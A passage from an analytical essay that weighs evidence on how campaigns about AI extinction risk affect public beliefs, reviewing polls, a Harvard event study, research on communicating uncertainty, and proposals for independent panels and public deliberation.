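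The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or fraud, at least in the few minutes afterward. They are weaker evidence about public debate. People can rate one concern higher without rating another lower, but newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, accordingly treats the effect on institutions' agendas and funding as an open question.

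The argument about institutions also has gaps. One version is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment would not necessarily reduce attention to present harms. A government worried about distraction could cover both subjects, since the experiments give little reason to expect that attention to one will reduce attention to the other.

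### How far messages move people's estimates

A longer text can change general attitudes without clearly changing the belief it is about. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, the participants viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether their views had changed about humans losing control of AI.

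The finding on safety testing is weaker than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, and the second set may have drawn more sceptical answers through its wording alone. They asked the question about society in the same words both times, which avoids this problem. In the main part of the study, 718 other people read neutral articles, and it made little difference whether these described AI in human terms, such as by saying that models "think". Campaign writers should probably worry more about what they claim than about such wording.

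Single arguments seem to have little effect on people's estimates of AI risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. People estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power, read one argument for taking the risk seriously, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%.

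One of the "arguments" was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, which suggests that many of the answers meant little. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they could type any number. If evaluators of a campaign ask people for the probability of extinction, the answers may reflect the format of the question rather than what people believe.

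An earlier round, which presented each argument with objections, had the opposite result: 21 people lowered their estimate and seven raised it. The numbers are small, but they show that a campaign could easily move opinion in either direction by choosing which side to include.

### The Harvard event

At a public event at Harvard University in March 2026, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% in about an hour, apparently a much larger effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and answered questions from the audience. Soares wrote the study with Kestin, so he was evaluating his own talk.

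The rise in the median exaggerates how much participants' answers changed. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers recorded each as its midpoint. The median, the 45th of the 89 ranked answers, jumped 20 points because it moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book about human extinction, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. About 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. People who would never attend such a talk might be bored or irritated by it, and the study can't show how many would be.

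Only 89 of about 180 attendees completed both surveys. The 29 people who raised their estimate were a third of those 89 but a sixth of the audience. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to skip the second survey, the average shift was smaller across the whole audience than among those who completed both.

Without a control group, the study also can't separate the effect of the arguments from other reasons for changing an answer. Some people may have wanted to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. Others may have forgotten their first answer, as people in the AI Impacts polls probably did. Forgetting alone should produce about as many falls as rises, but at Harvard there were 29 rises and six falls. The event probably persuaded some of those present.

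Whether it corrected them is another matter. The audience started well above the researchers' median of 5% and moved further away from it. If Soares is right about the danger, that was progress, and if most of the surveyed researchers are right, it was a step in the wrong direction. (The two questions differed slightly, because the Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.)

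The change in confidence is a warning sign either way. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate of the risk and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares interpret the newcomers' increased confidence as a sign of genuine learning. But an hour with one advocate, even one facing good questions, is not enough reason to become much surer about a question on which specialists disagree so widely.

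A better test would randomly assign volunteers from the general population to hear Soares alone, an equally able sceptic alone, both speakers, or a talk on another subject. If each speaker pulled listeners towards his own view and made them more confident, the organisers would know they were measuring persuasion.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A campaign can avoid false certainty by saying how uncertain its claims are. Experiments suggest that this reduces trust only slightly, though governments often fear it will make them look incompetent. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which some readers saw a figure with its uncertainty and others saw the figure alone. The small drop in trust, both in the numbers and in their source, occurred mostly when the uncertainty was expressed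 in words rather than as a numerical range.

Those experiments concerned uncertain facts, such as the number of unemployed people. Telling people that experts disagree may do more harm. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that it tended to have negative effects, whereas giving error ranges had positive effects or none. This is a problem for AI campaigns because the uncertainty about extinction is largely disagreement between experts.

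Hiding uncertainty can reduce trust later. In 2022 Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave 328 British adults a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that either expressed certainty or acknowledged uncertainty, then told them the vaccine might work less well than expected. Trust in the government fell more among those who had read the certain version, by about a third of a standard deviation. The experiment reproduces the BSE affair on a small scale, though the disappointing news came minutes after the announcement rather than years.

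An AI campaign would do best to use a numerical statement with its date and source, such as "In 2023, half of the AI researchers who answered one survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or less, but some put it far higher." People may not react as the writers expect. In the AI Impacts polls, an argument that cited experts' estimates of about 5% did worst at raising people's own estimates. One reader suggested that people's average estimate was already 24%, so the experts' figure lowered their estimates. A campaign that aims for accuracy should accept that result, even if its sponsors had hoped to raise the alarm.

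### Independent authors, expiry dates and deliberation

A sponsor's interests are less likely to shape a campaign if an independent body writes it. After the BSE Inquiry, the Food Standards Agency, a regulator separate from the agriculture ministry, promised that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so", as Just Food reported. *BSE in the UK* describes the agency's work as one of the more important efforts to restore confidence in British beef, but also finds that the agency was not fully transparent about the possibility of BSE in sheep. Independence seems to help, but an independent body can still be tempted to simplify.

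A government could give the final say over an AI course to a panel that includes both people who expect catastrophe and people who think the idea is fanciful. The members might agree on how to describe their disagreement even though they would not agree on a forecast. The organisers could easily test whether the public cares who is responsible for the course by showing the same lesson to randomly chosen groups under the name of a ministry, an AI company or an independent panel, then comparing how much each group believed and learned.

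Organisers can address claims that expire by dating and revising the content. The yearly updates in the US Senate bill are better than most programmes promise, but they may be too slow, judging by the FrontierMath scores. Organisers could put anything about what AI can't yet do on a web page that disappears unless somebody checks and renews it by a set date, rather than in filmed advertisements. A date alone is weaker protection, because people tend to remember a claim after they have forgotten when they read it.

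None of this helps with judgements of value. The usual proposal for those is public deliberation, in which organisers recruit a random cross-section of the population, give them balanced briefing material and access to opposing experts, and let them discuss the subject in small groups. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought about 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. Compared with a control group that did not attend, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most polarising proposals. Random recruitment and a control group make this much stronger evidence than the Harvard survey, though it doesn't prove that the new opinions were wiser.

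Deliberation changes the people who take part, but a country of 50 million adults can't include them all. A campaign could instead report what a smaller group concluded after deliberating, including the minority's views. Officials would have to accept that the group might recommend slowing down a technology the government is urging everyone to adopt.
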